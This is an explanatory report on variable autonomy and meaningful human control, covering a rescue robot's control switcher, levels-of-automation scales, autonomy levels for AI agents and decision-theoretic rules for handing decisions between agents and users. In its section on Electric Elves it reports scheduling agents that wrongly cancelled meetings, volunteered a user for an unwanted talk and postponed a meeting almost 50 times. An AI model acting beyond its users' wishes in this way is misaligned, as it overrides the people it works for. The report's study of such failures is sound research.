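# Variable and adjustable autonomy as a means of meaningful human control

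## What variable autonomy and meaningful human control mean

Variable autonomy is a system's ability to change, during operation, how much it decides without a human. Earlier robotics researchers called this adjustable autonomy. Meaningful human control is control that makes some human properly responsible for what a system does. Engineers developed variable autonomy to improve the performance of robots and their operators, while the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate over autonomous weapons. Since 2021, several authors have connected the two ideas, proposing that people can be responsible for a system if it can pass decisions back to them.

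*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes an engineering example, a small wheeled robot for searching damaged buildings. The robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and an operator runs it from a laptop. The operator can steer it with a joypad, which is called teleoperation, or click a point on a map and let the robot find its own way there. Each of these is an autonomy level, a named setting that fixes which decisions the machine makes and which the human makes. The operator switches between the two levels with a button on the joypad. Any change in who makes a given decision, in either direction, is a transfer of control, and a transfer from the machine to the human is a handover.

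Software on the robot, called the control switcher, can also switch between the levels. It compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that a route planner calculates is attainable, using a map that shows no unexpected obstacles. It smooths the shortfall over time so that brief dips do not trigger a switch. If the shortfall reaches about 0.07 metres per second, for a robot with a top speed of 0.4, and the robot is not reversing, the switcher changes the level, whoever is driving. Chiou and colleagues chose that threshold by replaying earlier trials and finding the settings that best reproduced when human operators had chosen to switch. They exempted reversing because a robot that is backing up is probably recovering from a problem.

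An alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message announce each change of autonomy level that the switcher makes. Operators who miss all three may experience mode confusion, meaning they are wrong about which level the system is in. Their situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next) depends entirely on the camera picture and the map, so it may be limited when they take control.

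### Five questions about a design

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes designs by which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, how (in steps or continuously), why (to prevent a problem or to correct one) and when.

Under "which", they list permissions (what the system may do on its own), obligations (how many tasks it carries), and capabilities, such as its access to information or to other agents. In the rescue robot, only the permission to steer varies. The operator picks the destination at both levels, and also has to judge whether a shape in the rubble is a person. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) drew up an earlier list for NASA of ways a system can be more autonomous. A rover has more autonomy if it can act on "find evidence of stratification in a rock" than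 if it needs "go straight 10 meters". It also has more if it runs its science instruments as well as its wheels, can override a harmful command, or can work alone for a year instead of a day. Any one of these can increase without the others, which is one reason a single numbered scale of autonomy fits real systems badly.

The robot is a mixed-initiative system because either the human or the machine can change the autonomy level. An earlier version was human-initiative because only the operator could change the level. Chiou and colleagues also tested a robot-initiative version, in which the operator had no button and had to accept whatever level the switcher chose. They classify systems by who has the authority to make the change, so a machine that only suggests a change and leaves the decision to the operator counts as human-initiative.

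Here, autonomy changes in steps between two levels. The designers note that they could add a third, in which a moderate shortfall brings some assistance with the steering, but autonomy would still change in steps rather than continuously.

The same robot's level of autonomy can be changed either to prevent a problem or to correct one. The switcher can only correct, because it reacts to progress already lost. An operator can act before a problem develops, for instance by taking the joypad when noise starts to appear in the sensor readings, before the navigation software goes wrong. Chiou and colleagues also found that people tend to return to the level they prefer, which is neither prevention nor correction.

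The rescue robot's autonomy can change at any moment during the task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) separates changes that designers plan into a task from ad hoc ones, and the rescue robot's are all ad hoc. Methnani and colleagues also count adjustments made in the design phase, which doesn't fit most definitions well. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers and defined variable autonomy as a robot becoming more or less autonomous while it is running, as circumstances change. By that definition, a level that designers fix permanently is not variable. The design phase still matters a good deal, because that is when someone chose the rule by which the operator can lose joypad control.

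### Fixed loops and shared control

Guidelines on AI tend to describe human oversight by the person's position relative to a "loop", the machine's repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person contributes to every decision. This suits uncertain work, but it is slow, and the person may lack the information to contribute usefully. A human on the loop supervises and steps in when needed, as when one worker watches several assembly robots. This depends on the supervisor keeping track of events and trusting the machines neither too much nor too little. A human out of the loop leaves the task to the machine, as when a car brakes faster than its driver could react. People in this position lose practice and are poorly prepared to step in if the machine fails.

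Each of these arrangements has its uses, and Methnani and colleagues object mainly to keeping one fixed while conditions change. Reinmund and colleagues describe a disaster robot that an operator can drive until its radio link fails. A robot that needs a human in the loop is then stranded, whereas one with variable autonomy can continue by itself. In *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming*, Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues (2024) likewise contrast static frameworks with the dynamic allocation of tasks.

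Human-on-the-loop supervision overlaps with variable autonomy. A supervisor who can take control with a joypad already has a human-initiative system with two levels of autonomy. A variable-autonomy design also specifies in advance the levels, the conditions for moving between them, and the information that the person taking over will need.

Reinmund and colleagues trace the distinction between shared and traded control to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank, early theorists of remote control. Human and computer *share* control when both are active at the same time and *trade* it when they take turns. In a typical shared system, the operator pushes the joypad, the software predicts where the operator wants to go, and a mathematical function blends their commands into one. The blend can range from the operator's command alone to the software's command alone. Usually only the software adjusts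 it, and the operator cannot change it.

Researchers disagree about whether shared control counts as variable autonomy. Theodorou and colleagues use variable autonomy as an umbrella term that includes shared control. Chiou and colleagues treat shared control as one possible autonomy level, and Reinmund and colleagues likewise hold that shared control does not by itself give a robot variable autonomy. The narrower usage is more helpful when responsibility is at issue. If control passes between human and robot in distinct steps, an investigator can look for when it passed and who had it afterwards. If their commands are blended continuously, it may be hard to tell whose command caused a collision.

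### From Mars rovers to responsible AI

Roboticists took an interest in variable autonomy as early as the 1970s. They hoped it would add flexibility in hostile environments, reduce operators' workload, and let people and machines each do what they were good at. Interest grew in the late 1990s, much of it at NASA. A radio signal to Mars and back can take up to 40 minutes, so nobody on Earth could steer a rover through a long mission. Astronauts on the surface could, but they would have little time for it, since the timetable that Dorais and colleagues cite left each of them seven hours a day for productive work. Full autonomy was beyond the technology, and expensive to attempt, because much of the effort would go into situations the rover was unlikely ever to meet. It was simpler to build a machine that could call on a human for help. The stated goal was to make human intervention as easy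 and as rarely necessary as possible. In the same period, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues built software for a robot arm that let a user step in at any level of a pick-and-place task, which they described in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*.

In 1999 AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium called Agents with Adjustable Autonomy, where "agents" included software as well as robots. Schreckenghost's contribution, *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, dealt with the programs people use to interact with automated space systems, at a time when NASA was cutting operations staff. In groups of software agents, what varies is often coordination, which can range from each agent deciding for itself to a single controller assigning all the tasks. The research spread under many names (traded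 control, sliding autonomy, adaptive autonomy, dynamic autonomy), and Reinmund and colleagues complain that authors define these terms loosely and compare them inconsistently.

The other motive came from disaster response. Operators who sent robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001 were short of sleep, could see little and made mistakes. At Fukushima in 2011, plant workers with brief training drove robots by hand for hours at a time in protective suits. Some of the robots had autonomous functions, and Chiou and colleagues attribute the reliance on manual control to a lack of trust. Responders are still reluctant to use such functions. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) reports on a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe with the German nuclear industry's emergency robot service. It identifies the demands on the operator's attention as the main limit on performance,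 and it recommends variable autonomy as a way to introduce autonomous functions gradually to responders who distrust them.

Until about 2020, the case for variable autonomy was mostly about performance, workload and acceptance. In 2021, Methnani and colleagues proposed it as a means of ensuring meaningful human control. Chiou, Booth and colleagues took this up in *Variable Autonomy for human-robot Teaming (VAT)* (2023), which brought the topic to the main conference on human-robot interaction. Methnani's later survey, *Who's in charge here?* (2024), addressed both roboticists and researchers on trustworthy AI. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024) applied both ideas to firefighting. The Rotterdam fire department already sends robots into situations too dangerous for its crews. In 2026, *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible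 multi-robot manipulation*, a paper on planning for factory-style robot teams, mentioned in passing that some researchers regard variable autonomy as a prerequisite for trustworthy AI.

### Control that makes someone responsible

An autonomous weapon is one that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics argued that such weapons could not make the distinctions the laws of war require, such as between fighters and civilians, and that giving a machine power over life and death is wrong in principle. They also warned that after a wrongful killing there might be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. In response, the campaign group Article 36 and others proposed the principle that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force. The principle appealed to many governments. Denmark declared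 that all use of force must remain under such control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Nobody had a worked-out account of meaningful human control. Existing phrases were inadequate because a person can be "in the loop" and still control nothing that matters, for example if the job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Without an agreed meaning, experts drew opposite conclusions from the same principle. Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, held that a human must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before launch.

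In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control, and most later writing on variable autonomy and control draws on it. They start from work on free will by Fischer and Ravizza (1998), who argued that people are responsible for an action when the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone needs help in the street fails the first test, because he sees the reason to go out but cannot act on it. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, so they turn these tests into necessary conditions for meaningful human control that apply to the whole system of people and machines.

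The first is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans. The term comes from Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. A system that reports whether children are near a target tracks that fact if it would report children when they are there and would not report them when they are absent. Meaningful control also requires the system to follow what people would want done about that fact. If a commander's reasons for the attack no longer held, the attack would have to stop.

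The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one human who understands, or is in a position to understand, both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be there when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink. With a complex machine, the person may be an operator, a commander or a designer, but the same person must both be able to understand what the machine can do and know that others may rightly blame them for its behaviour.

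A system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Suppose a developer could have discovered this by checking and accepts the blame for the errors. The system then meets the tracing condition, because a person can be held responsible, but fails the tracking condition, because it responds to snow rather than to the animal, which is what its makers cared about.

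In the reverse case, tracking holds but tracing fails. A weapon might respond to all the right reasons in the operation at hand, while its programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Tracing fails because neither group both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

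The theory does not require anyone to hold the controls or even to be nearby, so Asaro's demand is stricter than necessary. Roorda's is too weak, because following a procedure does not guarantee that a commander understands the weapon. Meaningful control also does not make the outcome good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

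Neither condition includes the transfer of control, so the link between variable autonomy and meaningful human control needs an argument, as the rescue robot shows. Suppose the operator, driving by joypad towards a point further into the building, stops to look at what may be a hand under a slab. The robot's speed is zero, the shortfall grows, and the robot is not reversing. The switcher's rules now transfer control to the robot, which sets off again for its goal. The operator can take control back with the button, if they notice in time. The switcher responded to the robot's speed but had no input for the operator's reason for stopping. Chiou and colleagues name sensitivity to context as one of two major challenges for such designs, along with conflict between operator and switcher over who is in control. This robot has variable autonomy by every definition above. Whether the ability to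 shift control back and forth also gives a human meaningful control over the robot is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the transfers work and how they affect the people who are handed control.

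## Levels of autonomy and why a single scale falls short

When the rescue robot's switcher takes steering away from the operator, the operator keeps their other decisions. Engineers usually describe such a change as a step up or down a numbered scale from fully manual to fully automatic. A number is convenient, but anyone trying to work out what the operator could have done about an accident needs to know which decision was transferred, and they often can't tell from the number.

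### The main scales

The best-known scale has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed it while studying the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook by Sheridan, the aim was to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. In the form that later authors usually reproduce, the levels run roughly as follows:

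1. The human makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, then informs the human only if asked.
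9. The computer acts, then informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

The steps between these levels are of different kinds. From level 2 to level 4 the computer's advice gets narrower, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. The step from 5 to 6 is probably the most important for responsibility, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the operator has dozed off, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead.

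Nearly all of the scale concerns choosing and acting, but machines also gather and interpret information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a submersible, a sonar that sweeps the seabed by itself acquires information. Software that marks some echoes as likely wreckage analyses it, a program that picks which echo to visit chooses the action, and the autopilot carries it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. The paper recommends choosing those ratings mainly by their effects on the people who would work with the system.

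Drivers are more likely to know the six-level scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car does all the driving under stated conditions, but someone must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can reach safety under its stated conditions even if nobody takes over, and a Level 5 car can do so anywhere a human could drive.

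Sheridan himself had doubts about this use of his idea. Forty years after the original report, he explained that he never meant levels as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a prime example of levels that don't suit their context.

### One number for many decisions

A single scale can give the same level to systems that work differently. Suppose a car has two motorway settings. In both, the car holds its speed and keeps to its lane while the driver watches the road, so both count as Level 2, but they differ in how a lane change starts.

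| Function | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping speed and distance | Car | Car |
| Steering within the lane | Car | Car |
| Watching for hazards | Driver | Driver |
| Deciding to change lane | Driver, by using the indicator | Car, unless the driver cancels within three seconds |
| Steering into the next lane | Car | Car |

Suppose the car pulls out in front of a motorcycle that its sensors missed. In setting A the driver ordered the manoeuvre, whereas in setting B the driver failed to cancel it within three seconds, perhaps while looking in the other mirror. A driver can prevent every lane change by doing nothing only in setting A. An investigator who knew only that the car was at Level 2 could not tell these cases apart.

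The ten-level scale does separate settings A and B if the investigator applies it only to the lane-change decision, which is at level 1 in A and level 6 in B. The scale gives no clear answer for the whole car, because the car controls its speed without human approval. Levels work fairly well for a single decision, and most of the problems come from assigning one level to a system that makes many decisions.

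Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 report on flight-deck automation, which found that several airlines had begun with a rigid hierarchy of levels. Experience in training and on the flight deck persuaded the airlines that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer separately, in combinations that can't be ranked from less automatic to more. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

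A scale can also omit a function. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 version of the SAE standard excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance because they don't control the car continuously. A car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian can be at Level 0, even though for a second or so it takes over what may be the most important decision of the journey.

Drivers have a simpler need, which is to know their duties at a given moment. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from the MIT AgeLab, reports that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". These labels are much coarser than the SAE scale, but they describe the person's job instead of the machine's. Both settings in the table would count as "driving", however, even though a person can have much less power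 to fulfil the same duty in one setting than in another.

### What people and machines need from each other

A list of functions is better than a single number, but it can still give the impression that human and machine work separately, each on their own items. Bradshaw, Johnson and colleagues argued against that impression in *The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (2013). Two of the myths they reject are that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels are a sound basis for planning research.

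A machine's autonomy can mean its self-sufficiency, which is its ability to do a task without help, or its self-directedness, which is its freedom to act without outside control. A rover might be able to cross a slope unaided, but that ability is wasted if its controllers forbid it to leave the path. Another rover might have more freedom than it can handle, such as permission to go anywhere when it gets stuck in sand. Even a machine with plenty of both is not necessarily a good partner, since the people who rely on it may no longer be able to follow what it is doing.

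Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues turned this criticism into a method called coactive design. The designer splits a job into small tasks and asks, for each one, who could do it, whether they could do it reliably alone, and who else could help. The answers determine what each party must be able to see and predict about the other's activity, and where it must be able to intervene.

Applying the method to the rescue robot would reveal a form of control that its two autonomy levels leave out. The robot can drive to a chosen point alone, but its laser scanner may misread a sheet of glass that the operator might recognise on camera. To help, the operator would need to see the planned route before the robot follows it and be able to bend the route around the glass. This feature would not change who drives, so the robot would still have the same two autonomy levels. However, the operator could now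 act on a reason that the robot couldn't detect, as the tracking condition requires.

Defenders of levels, such as Parasuraman and colleagues, did recognize that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it. Critics object that a level, once assigned, doesn't show how the work changes. Coactive design keeps this information but requires a long analysis of every new system, with data on what each party can do and how the work will flow. Van Tuijn et al. describe a lighter alternative, Team Design Patterns, which are reusable diagrams of who does and who controls each part of a job.

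### More automation with more control

On all of these scales, the human's part shrinks as the machine's part grows. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that this trade-off is a habit of thought and that designers should treat human control and computer automation as two separate axes. A phone camera is high on both. It focuses, sets the exposure and steadies the picture, while the user decides what to photograph and when, and can override the settings. An airbag is rightly high on automation and low on human control, because nobody could trigger one by hand in time.

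For a single decision at a single moment, though, more machine autonomy does mean less human control. If the car decided to pull out, the driver didn't make that decision. Autonomy and human control can vary independently only because a system makes many decisions, and automating the tedious ones can leave a person better able to make those they care about. An overall rating of human control would therefore hide which decisions the human controlled, just as an overall autonomy rating does, and someone assessing responsibility would still have to find that out.

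Advisers to the US military objected to levels for more practical reasons. The Defense Science Board, which published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012, thought that the armed forces were using too little autonomy, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. By autonomy, the Board meant only the automation of a particular function within programmed limits. But in a briefing, it recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. It objected that levels directed attention to the computer when what mattered was how the computer and operator worked together.

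*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) lists three facets of the replacement framework. One is the scope of control, or whether a decision concerns one vehicle or a whole mission. The other two are how the division of work should change between mission phases and what designers give up with each choice. The Board thus included change during operation in its basic description of a system, whereas designers who use a scale of levels have to add it afterwards as movement between levels.

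### The case for keeping levels

Levels still have defenders. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the dispute, which opened with a paper by David Kaber, an engineer who had helped to develop one of the earlier scales. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results and that the theory behind levels might not describe how people behave when they operate complex systems, but he still wanted to keep them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that levels are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that the adoption of the SAE scale is evidence that practitioners find them useful.

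Kaber's remedy was to describe each level in more detail, explaining how its division of work affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) gives the SAE scale as an example of one that needs these descriptions.

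*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the theory that merges the four functions and their levels into one quantity, the degree of automation. The theory predicts that as this degree goes up, routine work improves and people have less to do, but they lose awareness of the situation and cope worse if the automation fails. This is the best argument so far for a single scale, because even a crude number is useful if it predicts how people will perform.

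Researchers dispute whether it predicts this. The main support is an analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) that pooled 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators, objected that only four of the 18 had any participants who weren't students. They took those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of the five experiments, worse in another, and not significantly different in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, the operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

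Five studies are not many, and "no significant difference" may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect one. The trade-off could still hold in complex work, but it has little support there. Designers would most want a reliable prediction when the work is complex and dangerous. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict performance well for simple tasks.

They also doubt that practitioners want levels. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had been reviewing two well-known scales over its previous five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found the idea of levels useful. Nobody said yes. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether a crew should deal with many automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole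 crew should communicate with it. They found nothing on either question in the research on levels.

Other contributors wanted to supplement levels or give them a smaller role. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as one of three choices, along with which function to automate and when. According to Kaber, Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. Naikar objected that levels describe who does each task, while designers need to know who is able to do it. Her point matters for variable autonomy because a person's ability to take a decision back from the system may be important even when they don't use it.

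Kaber's 2019 presentation gives levels a smaller role than their early enthusiasts did. He recommends using them at the concept stage to sketch feasible ways to divide the work, then bringing in other methods, including coactive design, as the design becomes more detailed. That seems about right, since a level is a reasonable name for a setting early in the design, but someone who later has to judge an operator's conduct will need the list of functions.

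### The same dispute over AI agents

Software agents built on language models, which can browse the web, run code and operate a computer, have prompted new scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role. The paper illustrates them with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. The agent's model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the way it works with the user changes.

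| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request | Plans and runs the whole job |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the research | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Does the research, asking for preferences on the way | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
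| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or permission | Approves or rejects certain actions |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The same agent appears at every level, so its autonomy is the developer's choice and not an automatic result of better technology. The right-hand column makes this scale more informative about control than Sheridan and Verplank's, but the scale still bundles separate powers. A developer could build an agent that never consults the user about its plan but lets them take over the keyboard at any time. The user would be an approver by the first feature and a collaborator by the second.

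Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent operates, and they sketch a test for it. The assessor runs the agent alone and rates it at level 5 if it succeeds at enough tasks. If it doesn't, the assessor gradually increases the help it gets from a user until it does, and the amount of help determines the level. The rating therefore depends on capability as well as autonomy. An incompetent agent that acts without asking anyone would get a low autonomy rating because it needs so much help to succeed, even though its user has no more control over it than over a competent agent that acts the same way.

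Other definitions base autonomy on the agent's independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat it as the capacity to act without outside direction, grade it from none to full, and list it with three other properties: how much the agent can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also describes autonomy as a capacity, one of five dimensions on which software can be more or less of an agent. These profiles don't reduce an agent to one number, and they are useful for judging how dangerous it could be. They are less useful for describing a transfer of control, because an agent's capacities don't change when its user takes over.

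*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. It compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still get approval first. Reviewers rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, and that rating caps the autonomy they may permit, from A1 to A5. They then choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable, based on the possible harm, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. An advanced coding agent might be rated C4 but permitted only A3. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

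Their example is a data-engineering agent at the company, which reviewers rated as highly capable but deliberately held to a lower permitted level. This single case shows that reviewers can apply the scheme, but does not establish whether it prevents harm. The distinction between capability and permission is useful for variable autonomy because a transfer of control usually changes only what the machine is permitted to do, as with the rescue robot. Capability can also change during operation without anyone deciding to change it, for example when a sensor fails.

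Each rating is still a single scale, so separating the two does not solve the older problem. At A3, an agent may act if a human approves the action, if the action is reversible, or if some safeguard limits the damage. One A3 agent might ask before deleting a file, while another might delete it and keep a backup. A supervisor can prevent the first agent's mistake, but can only repair the second's after noticing it.

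## Calculating when to transfer control

The rescue robot's switcher changes the autonomy level when the shortfall in speed reaches about 0.07 metres per second. A threshold like this implies a judgement about how bad it is to switch too early compared with too late, even if nobody has stated it. Some researchers make that judgement explicit by putting a value on each possible outcome. They then estimate how likely each outcome is and choose the transfer of control with the best expected result.

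### Acting, asking or leaving the user alone

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a simple version of the calculation. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside the Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or leave the user alone.

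Either choice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility between 0 and 1. If the user wants help with probability p, the expected utility of acting is p times the utility of a wanted action, plus (1 − p) times the utility of an unwanted one. The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. Let a be the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want it, and b the utility lost by doing nothing when they do. The two options are equally good when (1 − p)a = pb, which gives the threshold

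p* = a / (a + b)

The program should act above p* and do nothing below it. Suppose both correct choices are worth 1, an unwanted appointment window 0, and a missed chance to help 0.5. Then a is 1, b is 0.5, and LookOut should act only if the probability that the user wants help is more than two-thirds.

LookOut could also ask the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than doing what the user wants. If asking is worth 0.9 when the user wants help and 0.8 when they don't, the single threshold becomes two. LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below one-third, act when it is above eight-ninths, and ask in between.

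The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. A user in a hurry loses more by not getting help, so the threshold falls. LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still assuming some set of utilities. The same is true of the rescue robot's threshold of 0.07.

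If the user ignored a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was good enough for a calendar assistant because an unanswered question delayed nobody else. The equations have no term for time spent waiting.

### Why a single transfer fails

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) deals with decisions that other people are waiting for. The researchers' group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each member a software agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but took an average of five minutes to answer a message at their workstation and an hour on a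 handheld device, while colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded a dozen features of each situation, what the user wanted done, and whether the user would let it make such decisions alone in future. From these records it built one set of rules for what to do and another for when to pass the decision to the user. After passing a decision over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, which kept everyone in the meeting room waiting too. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself.

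With the time limit, the system ran around the clock and made some serious mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with his division's director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday ran out of time waiting for him and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

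Scerri and colleagues blamed the rigid transfers of control. An agent that hands over a decision and waits indefinitely ignores how the delay affects everyone else. A fixed time limit shortens the wait, but it returns the decision to the agent even when the agent is likely to get it wrong. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Friday didn't plan ahead, so it made repeated delays when one long one would have been less of a nuisance.

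Their solution was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of two kinds of step. The agent can give the decision to someone, possibly with a time limit, or change its arrangements with the rest of the team to gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, then decides by itself. A longer strategy might be to ask, postpone the meeting, keep waiting for an answer, and then decide. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has the decision makes it. Because the agent can take a decision back, it can risk offering it to someone who is well informed but often unavailable.

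### The value of waiting for an answer

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate an expected utility for each one from four ingredients: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely they are to respond at each moment, what the delay costs, and what a change of deadline costs and gains. A decision is worth its expected quality minus the cost of waiting for it. For a strategy of asking the human and taking the decision back at time T, with qualities that stay constant, the expected utility is

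EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)]

Here Q_H and Q_A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t, r(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. The first term covers cases where the human replies in time, and the second covers cases where the agent takes the decision back.

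In an example invented for this report, a human makes a decision with quality 10 and the agent makes it with quality 6. The human replies at a constant rate of 0.1 a minute, so the average reply takes ten minutes. Waiting t minutes carries a penalty of 0.025t², so long waits are disproportionately bad.

If the agent decides at once, the result is worth 6. If it waits without limit, it always gets the human's decision, worth 10, but the wait is expected to reduce that value by 0.025 times the average of t². At this reply rate, the average of t² is 200, so the expected reduction is 5. That leaves 5, so the agent would have done better not to ask.

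The best strategy is to ask and then take the decision back. To find the right time, consider whether to wait a moment longer. The chance of a reply is 0.1 a minute, and a reply improves the decision by 10 − 6, so waiting gains 0.4 a minute. The cost of waiting rises by 0.05t a minute, which is the derivative of 0.025t². The agent should stop waiting when the two are equal:

0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.05t, so t = 8 minutes

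| Strategy | Chance that the human decides | Expected quality | Expected cost of waiting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 0% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask and wait without limit | 100% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, take back after 8 minutes | 55% | 8.203 | 0.956 | about 7.25 |

The result depends on how the loss from waiting grows. If each minute of waiting lost 0.3, waiting would always gain more than it lost, and the agent should leave the decision with the human for as long as it took. If each minute lost 0.5, the agent shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of a reply is constant and the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back.

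In the same example, suppose that at eight minutes the agent can reset the clock by moving the meeting. Deciding now would be worth 6, but starting again is worth about 7.25, so the agent should accept a penalty of up to 1.25 for postponing. If the penalty were only 1 every time, however, the agent would keep postponing every few minutes until the human replied, much like the Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times. To prevent this, the penalty has to rise with each postponement.

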